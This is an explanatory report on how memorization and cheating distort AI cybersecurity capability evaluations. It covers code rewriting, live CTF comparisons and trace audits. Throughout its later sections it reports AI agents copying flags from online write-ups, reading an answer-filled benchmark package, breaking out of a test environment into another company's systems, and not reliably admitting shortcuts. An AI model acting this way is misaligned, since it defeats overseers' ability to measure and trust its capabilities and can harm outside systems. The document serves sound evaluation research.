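# Code transformations as a check on memorization in AI cyber-capability evaluations

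## Contamination, rewritten code and what a changed score can mean

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm. In cybersecurity, the model has to find or exploit software vulnerabilities, usually as an agent that runs tools such as a command line over many steps. Common test items are capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), which are security puzzles where the solver exploits a planted weakness to recover a secret string, and real vulnerabilities that software maintainers have already fixed. Most of this material is public. Players post solutions to old CTFs, and maintainers publish advisories and patches, so a model may have read the answer during training. Researchers call this contamination, which means that the model was exposed to test items, their solutions or their source material before or during the test. Its score may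 therefore reflect recall.

One proposed remedy is to rewrite the test code without changing what the program does, for instance by renaming variables, and then run the model again. A drop in the score suggests that the model was remembering, but it could have another cause, because a rewrite changes more than the model's chance of recognizing the code. A stable score suggests that the model was reasoning, though it may still have relied on memories that don't depend on the code's wording.

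### From a score to a release decision

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document released with the model on September 3, shows how much these scores can matter. A newer card, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), followed in November. OpenAI rates its models under the Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone. At Critical, which is one level above High, the framework requires safeguards even for use inside the company.

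OpenAI had treated the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High and adapted its safeguards to that rating. In a notice of August 7, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out the Critical level for Astra and was pausing internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security controls. By September 1 it had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes several weeks in which the company delayed parts of development and release to strengthen the safeguards, and a plan to give only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber functions at first.

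One of the scores behind the decision came from ExploitBench, a set of 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. The agent receives the vulnerable source code, a short description of the bug and the patch that fixed it, and tries to turn the bug into an attack. Partial progress earns partial credit, and running arbitrary code in any of five attempts earns full credit. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol according to OpenAI's launch page. In the system card, OpenAI warned that contamination may have inflated the result. On one task, Astra failed to build a working exploit for the assigned flaw, CVE-2023-6702, then recalled a different public flaw, CVE-2024-0517, and used that to execute code.

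OpenAI responded by building a second set from 20 serious V8 vulnerabilities that became public between June and August 2026, after the model's knowledge cutoff. A secondary account, noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, reports scores of 39.0% for Astra and 11.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's earlier 100% includes partial credit, while OpenAI discusses the newer set in terms of how often the model achieved code execution, and the 20 newer flaws may be harder, so the gap between 100% and 39.0% does not show the size of the contamination. The rating also drew on tests in which OpenAI's experts set Astra to work on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, supervising only for safety and validation. In both, the model found unknown flaws and built working exploits.

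A score that is too low can lead a developer to treat a dangerous model as safe. If Astra had looked weaker than it was, OpenAI would have had grounds to keep it at High, and nothing would have triggered the extra isolation, encryption and monitoring. The harms the company planned against include a self-spreading exploit for a widely deployed system, disruption of industrial controls, and an intrusion into international finance with losses in the billions.

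An inflated score can lead to needless restrictions, and much of the burden falls on defenders. In OpenAI's tests of defensive work, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that called for a proof-of-concept exploit, which security teams use to confirm that a flaw is real, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue, the company's program for vetted users. For authorized practice attacks, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. If Astra's high scores had come from recall alone, those restrictions would have improved safety much less while hindering defenders just as much.

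### Five routes of contamination

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) sorts contamination into five types according to which remedy fails against each. The table lists the types with illustrations from cybersecurity.

| Type | What reaches the model | Illustration | What closes the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test item, in any wording | A CTF together with its posted solution | Keeping the test private |
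| Derivative | The material behind the item | The advisory and patch for a real flaw | Control over where items come from; items that require combining several sources |
| Temporal | The outcome that the item asks for | A flaw that became public before the training cutoff | Items still unresolved at the cutoff |
| Distributional | A pattern that many items share | A new CTF on a familiar template | Changes that keep the tested skill intact; fresh items from a published generator |
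| Acquired | The answer, during the test itself | A fix in the project's version history | Isolation, cleaned environments, review of transcripts |

Angulo and colleagues count prior exposure as contamination only when it lets the model reach the score without using the capability the test is meant to measure. Astra's recall of CVE-2024-0517 is weak evidence that the model can find unknown flaws, which the first condition for Critical requires. Recall can still be dangerous, because an attacker could use what the model remembers against an unpatched browser. Whether to discount it therefore depends on the claim the score is meant to support.

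Derivative contamination limits what rewritten code can achieve more than any other type. Angulo and colleagues call it endemic to cybersecurity, as to law and clinical genomics, because someone must document the truth publicly before anyone can build a test item on it. A benchmark of real vulnerabilities needs confirmed ones, and confirmation usually produces an entry in the public catalog of flaws (the source of "CVE" numbers), a patch, and often a researcher's detailed write-up. Even if an evaluator renames every variable in the vulnerable program, the public report stays in the training data, and a model may still connect it to the rewritten program through what the code does. Angulo and colleagues separate direct from derivative contamination by asking whether keeping the benchmark private would have prevented the exposure. For Astra's shortcut on ExploitBench, it would not have, since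 accounts of CVE-2024-0517 were public regardless of the benchmark.

Evaluators can avoid contamination by choosing material that was not in the models' training data. OpenAI tried to do this with its set of newer vulnerabilities and with SRE-Bench, which asks a model to work out the logic of compiled programs that their developers never released. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute built a new simulated company network without planting a route into it, then asked the models to find one.

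Training on paraphrased or translated test items still counts as direct contamination. Angulo and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which Yang and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on rephrased test items, which raised its performance on the original test to the level of GPT-4. A rewritten code benchmark reverses the order, because the model may have been trained on the original code and is tested on the rewritten version. The result is still a reason to expect that some recall survives a change of wording.

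In this scheme, rewriting is the remedy for distributional contamination, where a model handles a new item by its resemblance to a stock pattern. Angulo and colleagues describe models that do well on newly written word problems but fail when someone renames the characters, alters the numbers or adds an irrelevant clause. They ask evaluators to choose the family of changes before scoring and to report scores on both the original and changed items, with intervals. A difference within chance variation is no evidence of distributional contamination, while a larger one is "evidence, not proof".

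Rewriting the code does little to prevent acquired contamination, where an agent finds the answer during the run, in leftover files or on the web. Isolating the test environment can also fail. In July 2026, agents taking a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym broke out of their test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Accounts differ on whether the agents got an answer key from that breach.

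Readers of published evaluations can seldom tell which routes of contamination were possible. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders apply the taxonomy to system cards, benchmark papers and third-party reports. None of the 38 documents in the final count addressed all five types or fully reported its controls on derivative contamination. The coders often disagreed about when a category applied, so the smaller percentages in the audit are rough.

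### Rewriting a program without changing its behavior

A semantics-preserving transformation is a rewrite of a program that leaves its behavior unchanged for every input. Rao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *CODEMORPH*, give a formal definition. Let *P* be the original program, *P′* the rewrite, *I* the set of possible inputs, and *f* the function that maps a program's input to its output. Then *P′* preserves the semantics of *P* if

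*f*<sub>P</sub>(*x*) = *f*<sub>P′</sub>(*x*) for every *x* in *I*.

Their full definition also allows *P′* to take extra parameters, as long as they never affect the output. Their tool, CODEMORPH, uses a language model to apply 26 kinds of transformation to test programs, from renaming functions to rewriting loops in a different form.

For example, a small Python function might take daily rainfall for a city and for a stretch of coast and return the difference between the totals.

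```python
def rainfall_gap(city, coast):
    city_total = 0
    for day in city:
        city_total += day
    coast_total = 0
    for day in coast:
        coast_total += day
    return city_total - coast_total
```

Identifier renaming replaces the names of variables, functions and classes and leaves everything else as it was:

```python
def f(a, b):
    c = 0
    for d in a:
        c += d
    e = 0
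    for d in b:
        e += d
    return c - e
```

Some authors call this obfuscation, a word that more often means rewriting code to make it hard to read by any method. Refactoring reorganizes the code instead. In this version the repeated loop moves into a shared function:

```python
def total(days):
    result = 0
    for day in days:
        result += day
    return result

def rainfall_gap(city, coast):
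    return total(city) - total(coast)
```

Given a city with readings of 2 and 4 and a coast with readings of 1 and 2, all three versions return 3. They are short enough that a reader can check that they agree on any other list of numbers. Evaluators rarely have a proof that two versions of real software are equivalent, and no general procedure can decide this for arbitrary programs, so they rely on tests and similar checks. Because a language model can produce a rewrite that does not compile or that behaves differently, Rao and colleagues compile each rewrite, use three language models to check whether it still matches the original in meaning, and discard the rewrites that fail.

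Tests can miss a difference even in a harmless case. The rainfall function has an obvious shorter form:

```python
def rainfall_gap(city, coast):
    return sum(city) - sum(coast)
```

Every test with whole numbers will pass, but in Python 3.12 and later the built-in `sum` adds decimals more accurately than a plain loop. For a city with ten readings of 0.1 and a coast with one reading of 1.0, the short form returns zero and the original returns a tiny negative number. This discrepancy is trivial in a weather report, but such gaps matter more in a security test because many vulnerabilities appear only on unusual inputs. A rewrite can remove the flaw or introduce another and still pass a test suite of ordinary inputs.

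Researchers who study copied code have a scale for how much two pieces of code differ. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2026) restates it from earlier work.

| Clone type | Difference from the original | Rainfall example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Layout, spacing and comments only | The first version with a comment added |
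| 2 | Names, fixed values or data types | The version with `f`, `a` and `b` |
| 3 | Some statements added, deleted or modified | The version with the shared `total` function |
| 4 | Different code that performs the same function | The version with `sum`, for whole numbers |

Renaming produces a type 2 clone, refactoring usually produces type 3, and a thorough reorganization approaches type 4. The scale measures resemblance and does not guarantee that two programs behave the same. For example, if the city total started at 5 instead of 0, the result would still be a type 2 clone of the original, but its answers would be wrong.

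Some researchers have used the scale to sort leaked benchmark code. Gurioli and colleagues build a tool that traces generated code back to training data, but they restrict it to types 1 and 2. A type 3 or 4 match might rework one source or generalize from many, so they see no way to identify a single true origin. An evaluator who rewrites a test program heavily faces the same difficulty. The further the program moves from its original, the less likely the model is to recognize it, but the harder it becomes to tell whether a correct answer draws on that original or on general knowledge of similar programs.

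### Reading a lower score

If a model solves fewer tasks after the code is rewritten, it may have been recalling memorized answers that the new code no longer triggers. Rewriting is meant to expose this effect, but at least three other causes can produce the same drop in score.

Descriptive names make code easier to understand. A programmer can tell what `rainfall_gap(city, coast)` is for by reading it, but has to work out what `f(a, b)` does. Someone who had never seen either version would be slower with the second, and a model may be too. Names can also reveal information that the test designers meant to withhold. In a biology test in the Astra system card, OpenAI asked models to pick out the proteins that bind to a target, without telling them that each group of five held exactly one. Some intermediate versions of the model inferred this from the name of a setting in the test environment,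 which contained the phrase "single_true". Renaming that setting would have removed a clue that had nothing to do with training data.

Rewriting code can also add work for the agent. Refactored code may spread one operation over several functions, and junk statements make code longer. An agent with a fixed budget of tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) may then run out before it finishes. OpenAI, for example, capped the tokens in its ExploitGym runs. Angulo and colleagues argue that a claim of inability without a stated budget describes the test setup's limits, not the model's. Only 13% of the documents in their audit fully reported the budget.

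A faulty rewrite can also change the score. If the transformation removes the vulnerability or breaks the build, the task cannot be solved. A careless edit can raise the score by creating a new, easier flaw.

Rao and colleagues found that code completion accuracy fell by an average of 24.67% across five programming languages after CODEMORPH rewrote the code, and they conclude that the method reduces contamination. Losing the ability to recall memorized code would produce such a fall. But the transformations include adding functions that nothing calls and loops that never run, which would probably make the code harder to complete even for a model that had never seen the original. Researchers use "brittleness" to mean a fall in performance after a change that should not matter to the task, and it can occur without any contamination.

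An unseen control helps to separate these causes. It consists of comparable items that the model cannot have met in training, put through the same transformation. On the control items the model has no recall to lose, so any fall there comes from the side effects of rewriting. The evaluator subtracts one fall from the other:

estimated lost recall = (fall on possibly seen items) − (fall on unseen items).

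In a hypothetical example, rewriting the code lowers a model's score from 80% to 60% on old challenges and from 50% to 35% on new ones. The drop is 20 points on the old set and 15 on the new, which leaves only five points to attribute to recall. Without the new challenges as a control, an evaluator might attribute all 20 points to memorization and rate the model's ability far too low, which could lead them to judge a dangerous model safe.

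The subtraction works only if the two sets are similar in difficulty, length and reliance on names, and the rewrite is equally sound in both. Sample size also matters, because one task in a set of 20 moves the score by five percentage points. Even with a well-matched control, the subtraction measures only the recall that the rewrite removed, not any recall it left in place.

### Reading an unchanged score

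A model that works out each program's behavior by reasoning from the code should score about as well after the code is rewritten with new names and a different layout.

A score can also hold steady after a rewrite because the model still remembers the flaw. The rewrite may leave enough of the program's structure for the model to recognize it, or the rest of the task may identify the flaw. In ExploitBench, the agent also receives a description of the bug, the patch and the project's history, any of which could point to a public report even after the variables are renamed. An evaluator who takes a steady score as proof of reasoning may then overestimate the model's ability and restrict it unnecessarily.

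Rao and colleagues ran a preliminary experiment with StarCoder, a code model with a public training set. They took one Python program and one Go program from that set, so StarCoder could have memorized them. They rewrote each program in 26 ways, one transformation at a time, and asked StarCoder to complete the results. It was right 94.3% of the time, and they concluded that a single transformation has little effect. StarCoder may have recognized the programs despite the changes, or a competent code model may be able to complete two ordinary programs without having memorized them.

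A score may also stay the same after the code is rewritten because the task is too easy to show a difference. A model with ability to spare can lose some help from memory and still succeed. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench at the lowest reasoning effort, so a rewritten version might reduce its recall without lowering its score.

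## Reused and live hacking challenges compared

Evaluators can look for contamination without rewriting any code by testing the same agent on old public challenges and on new ones with no published solutions. If the agent does much better on the old set, recall is one possible reason. Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) made this comparison for CTFs in *CTFusion* and found that agents solved 14.4% of the reused challenges and 6.3% of the new ones.

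### Entering agents in live competitions

Organizers hold hundreds of CTFs every year, and a competition in progress has challenges that cannot have been in any model's training data. CTFusion is a program that enters AI agents in such competitions. Each account on a competition's scoreboard represents a team, so giving each agent its own account would add extra teams and distort the rankings. If the agents shared an account, the first to solve a challenge would spoil it for the others, who would see it marked as solved.

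Lee and colleagues placed a relay between the agents and the competition server. The agents play as a single team, but the relay records each agent's progress separately. It forwards only the first correct flag for a challenge and checks later submissions itself. The agents download challenges through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to outside tools, so different agents can use the same setup.

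Lee and colleagues tested three models, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each in two agent programs, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER. In July and August 2025, they entered these six pairs in CubeCTF, UIUCTF, WWCTF, SekaiCTF and scriptCTF, which had between 16 and 55 challenges each. The published percentages are consistent with a total of 176 live challenges. For the reused set, the researchers took 180 of the 210 challenges in NYU CTF Bench, a public collection from competitions held between 2017 and 2023. An agent had three attempts at each challenge, with about $3 of model use per attempt, and had to succeed only once for the challenge to count as solved.

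| Model | Agent | NYU CTF Bench | Live competitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | EnIGMA | 19.44% | 9.66% |
| GPT-4.1 | D-CIPHER | 14.44% | 5.11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | EnIGMA | 12.22% | 5.11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | D-CIPHER | 10.56% | 5.11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | EnIGMA | 17.22% | 6.82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | D-CIPHER | 12.78% | 5.68% |
| Average | | 14.4% | 6.3% |

All six pairs did at least twice as well on the reused challenges. The live figures rest on few successes (5.11% of 176 is nine challenges), and Lee and colleagues could not repeat the competitions often enough to compute reliable confidence intervals. The models are also old. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and two later models exceeded that trend. Current agents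 would probably score much higher on both sets, and the gap between the sets may have changed too.

### Difficulty as a rival explanation

Contamination is a plausible cause of the gap. The three models' knowledge cutoffs range from April 2024 to early 2025, later than every challenge in the reused set, and many of those challenges have public write-ups. But Lee and colleagues had no access to the training data, and they name task difficulty as the other main explanation. They call their analysis "suggestive rather than conclusive".

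To compare difficulty, Lee and colleagues used the weights that the website CTFtime assigns to competitions based on participation, results and community votes. The live events averaged 39.64 and the reused ones 31.64. Lee and colleagues regard these averages as broadly comparable, but the live events were harder on average by this measure, which could lower the live scores even if no memorization had occurred.

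The weights are too coarse to correct for this. UIUCTF had the highest weight of the five live events, 69.35, yet all six pairs earned a place in its rankings. CubeCTF had a weight of only 24.71, but two of the six pairs failed to earn a place. SekaiCTF had a weight of 55.00, and only one pair earned a place. A weight also describes a whole event, while agents succeed or fail on individual challenges.

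The mix of challenge types also affects the score. On the reused set, the agents solved 26.7% of miscellaneous puzzles, 18.4% of reverse-engineering challenges and 4.8% of forensics challenges. They would score lower on a live set with more forensics challenges and fewer miscellaneous puzzles, even if they had never seen either set. The average rates of 14.4% and 6.3% pool all categories without adjusting for the mix.

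The three models scored 2.2 to 2.4 times as high on the reused set as on the live set, and they ranked in the same order on both. A live set that was harder for every model would produce this pattern, and so would contamination if all three had learned from the same public write-ups. An evaluator can hold the underlying puzzle fixed by testing models on both an original challenge and a rewritten version of it, as Evolve-CTF does.

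In another comparison that kept the challenges fixed, Lee and colleagues reran D-CIPHER on the reused set with an added instruction to ignore any pre-trained knowledge of the assignment and rely on reasoning. GPT-4.1's solve rate fell from 14.4% to 9.4%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 12.8% to 10.0%. The two models' combined solves fell from 49 to 35 out of 360, a relative drop of 29%, which Lee and colleagues attribute largely to contamination.

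This experiment rules out a difference in difficulty, but it relies on instructing the models not to use what they remember, and a model has no dependable way to do that. The instruction may also make the models use less of their general security knowledge, which would lower their scores even on challenges they had never seen. Lee and colleagues ran the test only on the reused set, so they could not measure this side effect on unseen challenges.

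### Recall and looking up the answer

Lee and colleagues use "contamination" only for memorization, and they call looking up an existing solution during the test "cheating". Angulo and colleagues class such lookups as acquired contamination.

To see how much look-ups could raise scores, Lee and colleagues gave D-CIPHER a web-search tool and told it to start each challenge with a search, as human players often do. Its success rate on the reused challenges rose from 12.59% to 24.07%, or from 68 solves to 130 across the three models. The logs contained 71 cases in which the agent used an existing solution, copying the flag itself in 63 and following a write-up in eight. For one challenge, the agent installed the benchmark's software package, which contained every flag, and read the answer from it.

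Some of the searching was legitimate. On a challenge called "target_practice", the agent read general tutorials about CTF techniques and then analyzed the program on its own. The rise to 24.07% therefore reflects both copied answers and ordinary research. It is also weak evidence of how often agents look for answers unprompted, because the prompt's sample plan included research into "techniques and solutions".

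Evaluators have found in their own logs that agents sometimes look up solutions unprompted. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched past evaluations by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In at least 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 CTF challenges, they found that an agent had solved the task by searching online. CAISI traced three of these cases to GPT-5 and one to o3. Agents also often guessed flags, but never correctly.

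AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model checked sometimes attempted a shortcut in the institute's cyber tests, commonly by searching the internet for solutions. The models did not reliably admit to this when asked. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability score.

Lee and colleagues found 71 look-ups by an agent with web search. In a separate experiment, they found a 29% drop in success when the prompt told the agent to ignore prior knowledge. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) confuses look-ups with recall and combines the two results, reporting 71 "memorization events" and a 29% drop in success after removing them.

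Renaming variables does little to prevent look-ups, because an agent can still search the web for the challenge's title or description. For "target_practice", the test server also gave the agent a label that identified the competition and year. An evaluator can change such labels too. In *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, a review of automated hacking systems, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) describe CHECKMATE, a project that anonymized its test systems for this reason. They point out that removing names does not erase what a model remembers about exploiting a type of flaw.

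### Where individual flags came from

A success rate does not show how an agent got any particular flag. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (August 2026), Milner, Shao and colleagues examined execution traces, the step-by-step records of what each agent did and what came back. Using D-CIPHER, six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, made a total of 1,435 attempts at 240 challenges from four public benchmarks.

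Milner and colleagues built a tool, CTF-Abacus, that looks for the first step that genuinely exploits the target and the first appearance of the flag in each trace. If the flag came from the target after a genuine exploit, the tool classifies the solve as an executed attack. Human reviewers examined all 127 cases in which the flag appeared only in the model's reasoning. Security researchers also rechecked a tenth of the tool's verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of the "genuine solve" verdicts and 86.7% of the "no demonstrated exploit" verdicts.

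The agents recovered 1,056 flags. The counts below follow from the totals and percentages that Milner and colleagues published.

| Source of the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An attack carried out in the test environment | 770 | 72.9% |
| Worked out in the model's reasoning, as human reviewers confirmed | 115 | 10.9% |
| Exposed in the environment, with no attack needed | 151 | 14.3% |
| Recalled from training | 9 | 0.9% |
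| Looked up outside the environment | 8 | 0.8% |
| Leaked, guessed or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

The last four rows make up the 16.2% of flags that Milner and colleagues call unsupported. That share varied from 8.6% on the CTFTiny benchmark to 31.0% on Cybench. When they counted only executed attacks, the models' scores fell by between 17.4% and 22.6%.

Most of the unsupported flags came from faults in the challenges. In the Cybench challenge "robust-cbc", all six models obtained the flag without the intended attack because the challenge exposed it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), which audited 1,518 traces from 22 models on 23 Cybench challenges, reports that robust-cbc was one of five on which every pass came from cheating when the prompt did not warn against it. CAISI once found a Cybench flag accidentally included in a configuration file that agents could read.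 Renaming variables would leave such a flag in place, so the score would stay the same even though the agent had neither remembered the solution nor reasoned its way to it.

The nine recalled flags give a minimum estimate of memory's influence, because Milner and colleagues count only recalled flags, not recalled methods. An agent may recall from a write-up which weakness a challenge contains and then exploit it step by step. Its trace would look the same as that of an agent that found the weakness unaided, and CTF-Abacus would record an executed attack.

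One case study suggests how a model's memory of a challenge can stay hidden. DeepSeek V4 Pro had to download and run a program to get the flag, but the download kept failing. The agent called the challenge "well-known" and supplied the correct flag anyway. If the download had worked, the agent might have run the program as intended, and the trace would not have shown that it already knew the flag. In another case, Claude Opus 4.8 could not reach its target, so it found the organizers' public write-up and took the flag from there.

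EnIGMA's developers had earlier noticed Claude 3.5 Sonnet producing flags from memory. In a single response, the model sometimes wrote its own commands and invented the computer's replies, in some cases ending with a flag, without using the test environment. The developers called this soliloquizing. Peng and colleagues recount that it affected 38.4% of the model's runs on InterCode-CTF, an older set of beginner-level challenges, with a solution leakage rate of 14.1%. They suspect that the benchmark's age made it more likely to be in the training data. They also regard the behavior as a sign of a model breaking down on a task that is hard for it.

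A flag that an agent reports with no steps leading to it is evidence of recall only if the flag is correct. Peng and colleagues tested 13 agent systems on challenges from a set that the security company XBOW had commissioned as original work to reduce the chance of memorization. Eight of the systems reported a false flag at least once, for example by mistaking encoded text for the real flag.

### Older and newer vulnerabilities

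If recall raises scores, models should do better on vulnerabilities that became public before their training cutoff. In *PentestEval*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested this on a benchmark of 346 tasks in 12 simulated systems, which divides an attack on a web system into separate stages. For each of nine models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7, they sorted the tasks by the model's cutoff date. They found no consistent advantage for older vulnerabilities across the stages and concluded that exposure to public reports had little effect.

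All nine models did better on the older group at the stage of listing weaknesses that might affect a target, but worse at the stage of writing a working exploit. Their lists overlapped more with the experts' list for the older group, by 0.10 to 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their success rates at writing exploits were 29 to 75 percentage points lower, and five of the models produced no working exploit for an older vulnerability.

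What the models were given may partly explain this. For exploit writing, the prompt included the details of the vulnerability, so memory could help less. For listing weaknesses, a model received only a profile of the target and had to plan web searches, so knowledge from training could have helped more. But a well-documented flaw is also easier to find through a search, whether or not the model remembers it.

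A larger problem is that Yang and colleagues group vulnerabilities published after the cutoff with 83 that have no CVE entry, such as weak passwords and configuration mistakes. For Claude 3.7, those 83 make up most of the 96 in the "newer" group, so the comparison is mainly between cataloged and uncataloged flaws. If uncataloged flaws are harder to find by searching but easier to exploit, both patterns would appear without any recall. Comparing only cataloged flaws from before and after the cutoff would avoid the problem, but it would leave only 13 newer ones for Claude 3.7.

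## Rewritten capture-the-flag challenges

Evolve-CTF, a tool from Imperial College London and AISI, keeps each puzzle and rewrites the code around it, which avoids comparing different puzzles. In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Gorzynski and colleagues (2026) used it to turn 16 public challenges into 384 versions, on which they tested 13 model configurations. Renaming every variable, function and class lowered the average solve rate from 98.0% to 97.3%. Inserting four kinds of irrelevant material together lowered it by 34 points, to 64.0%. Most of the evidence suggests that this larger drop occurred because the rewritten files took more work to read, and agents reached the limit of 200,000 tokens per attempt before solving the challenge.

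### Twenty-four versions of each challenge

The method comes from metamorphic testing, a way to test software when nobody knows the right output in advance. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, then checks for that effect. For example, a program that computes sines should return the same value for *x* and for π − *x*, whatever that value is. Compiler testers write two programs that must behave identically, compile both, and treat any difference as a compiler bug. Other researchers have tested language models this way in programming, mathematics and logic. As far as Honarvar and colleagues know, they are the first to do so with CTFs.

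A lower score on a rewritten challenge can have more than one cause, whereas if two equivalent programs behave differently once compiled, the compiler is at fault. Honarvar and colleagues say that the versions of a CTF in Evolve-CTF share one solution but "differ dramatically in how easily they can be solved". They contrast this with Turbulence, an earlier benchmark from some of the same researchers, which groups coding problems of similar difficulty that need different solutions.

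Evolve-CTF works on challenges written in Python and makes these kinds of change:

- Renaming replaces the program's identifiers with programming terms or with random strings in several languages.
- Insertion adds one kind of material that has no effect on the result: loops that never run, conditional or error-handling blocks, unused functions, or comments. Some of the comments are misleading and others are gibberish.
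- Combined insertion adds all four kinds, with fewer of each, so that the file ends up about as long as it would with one kind alone.
- Obfuscation passes the file through a third-party tool that makes the code very hard to read.

An evaluator can keep or replace the names, choose one of six insertion settings (none, one of the four kinds, or the combination), and apply the obfuscator or not. That gives 2 × 6 × 2 = 24 versions, including the original.

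Each challenge comes with a solution script that recovers the flag. Evolve-CTF uses this script after each rewrite to confirm that the challenge is still solvable, which catches rewrites that break the program or remove its weakness. The check covers only the intended route to the flag, so it would miss an easier route that a rewrite opened by accident. Such a shortcut would tend to raise scores, though, and no rewritten version had a higher average score than the original.

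Honarvar and colleagues started with 18 Cybench challenges and 20 InterCode challenges that had Python-based solutions. They wanted challenges that models could already solve, since making an unsolvable challenge harder would reveal little. In trials, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 reliably solved two of the Cybench challenges and 19 of the InterCode ones, and almost never solved the rest within the same token limit. Honarvar and colleagues then dropped five InterCode challenges because their files contained deliberate syntax errors that Evolve-CTF could not process or their stored solutions were faulty or missing. This left two Cybench challenges and 14 InterCode challenges.

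The 13 configurations came from nine models released between June and December 2025, among them Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek V3.2. Four of the nine also ran with a high reasoning setting. The agents could use a command line and run Python, and they had three chances to submit the right flag. Each configuration attempted each version five times, for a total of 24,960 attempts, or 1,040 for each of the 24 kinds of version.

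### Solve rates

The table gives average solve rates across all challenges and configurations, with 90% confidence intervals in parentheses.

| Change to the code | Original names | Renamed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% (96.7–99.3) | 97.3% (95.8–98.9) |
| Comments | 97.0% (95.1–98.9) | 96.1% (94.1–98.1) |
| Conditionals | 95.1% (93.0–97.2) | 91.0% (88.0–93.9) |
| Functions | 94.3% (91.9–96.8) | 89.4% (86.2–92.7) |
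| Loops | 88.5% (85.4–91.5) | 81.2% (76.9–85.4) |
| All four insertions | 64.0% (58.9–69.2) | 55.7% (50.3–61.1) |
| Obfuscator alone | 28.4% (22.8–33.9) | 27.1% (21.7–32.6) |

Renaming alone lowered the solve rate by 0.7 percentage points, or about seven of 1,040 attempts, and the two intervals overlap almost entirely. The obfuscator had a larger effect than any other change. All 12 versions that used it had solve rates between 22.9% and 28.8%, regardless of what other changes Evolve-CTF had made to the code first.

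When each kind of insertion was used alone, loops lowered the score by 9.5 points, conditionals by 2.9, functions by 3.7 and comments by 1.0, for a total of 17.1. Using all four together lowered it by 34.0 points, about twice as much, even though the combined version contains fewer insertions of each kind.

A fixed token limit could produce this excess. A change that raises the number of tokens a solution needs from 80,000 to 150,000 does not affect the score, but another 60,000 puts the attempt over the limit, so it fails. Lost recall could also produce the excess. A model that can recognize a challenge from any of several features may still recognize it after one kind of change but not after four. The excess alone is therefore not enough to distinguish extra work from lost recall.

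Honarvar and colleagues conclude from the renaming result that models are highly robust to disrupted names, contrary to the hypothesis that meaningful names help them reason about code. The right-hand column of the table suggests a narrower conclusion. Renaming lowered performance by less than one point when the program was otherwise unchanged or had only extra comments, but by 4.1 points with inserted conditionals, 4.9 with functions, 7.3 with loops and 8.3 with the combination. Meaningful names may matter little in a short, clean file but more when the agent has to find the working parts among code that does nothing. This is tentative because the intervals for the combined versions overlap.

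The averages also include three InterCode challenges that only require running a script, sometimes with a password or other input. Agents solved nearly every version of them, obfuscated or not, often without trying to understand the code. These three challenges contribute almost 19 points to every average in the table. If agents solved them every time, the averages for the other 13 challenges would be about 98% for the originals, 56% for the combined insertions and 12% for the obfuscator alone. Honarvar and colleagues see a compelling case for excluding such challenges from evaluations and suggest using Evolve-CTF to find them.

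### Signs of extra work

In 97.9% of failed attempts, the agent reached the token limit. It submitted three wrong flags in 1.1% and hit InterCode's limit of 50 messages in 1%. Honarvar and colleagues infer that the rewrites seldom led models into faulty reasoning but made the challenges take more work, so many agents ran out of tokens before they were confident enough to submit a flag.

The 97.9% figure pools all 24 versions, and based on the published solve rates, about 85% of the failures came from obfuscated ones. The combined insertions might have caused failures of a different kind, but the totals allow for few of them. Even if every wrong-flag and message-limit failure in the experiment had occurred on the two unobfuscated versions with combined insertions, the token limit would still account for more than 70% of the failures on those versions.

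Agents made 4,440 tool calls on the original challenges, 4,535 on the renamed ones and 8,776 on those with combined insertions. Calls per attempt rose from about four to about eight. Much of the increase came from commands that search a file or print part of it. Calls to `grep`, which searches files, rose from at most 26 on the originals to 1,786, and calls to `sed`, which agents used to display selected lines, rose from 124 to 943. Calls to `cat`, which prints a whole file, stayed at about 1,130.

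An agent that could no longer recall an answer would also have to use more tools and might run out of tokens. But on the original challenges, the agents were already reading files and running Python, averaging about one `cat` call and nearly two Python calls per attempt, so they were not simply reciting flags. Renaming removes some of the most recognizable text in a program, yet it increased the number of tool calls by only 2%. The agents began searching through files under the combined insertions, as a person would when faced with a cluttered program, whether or not they had seen the original.

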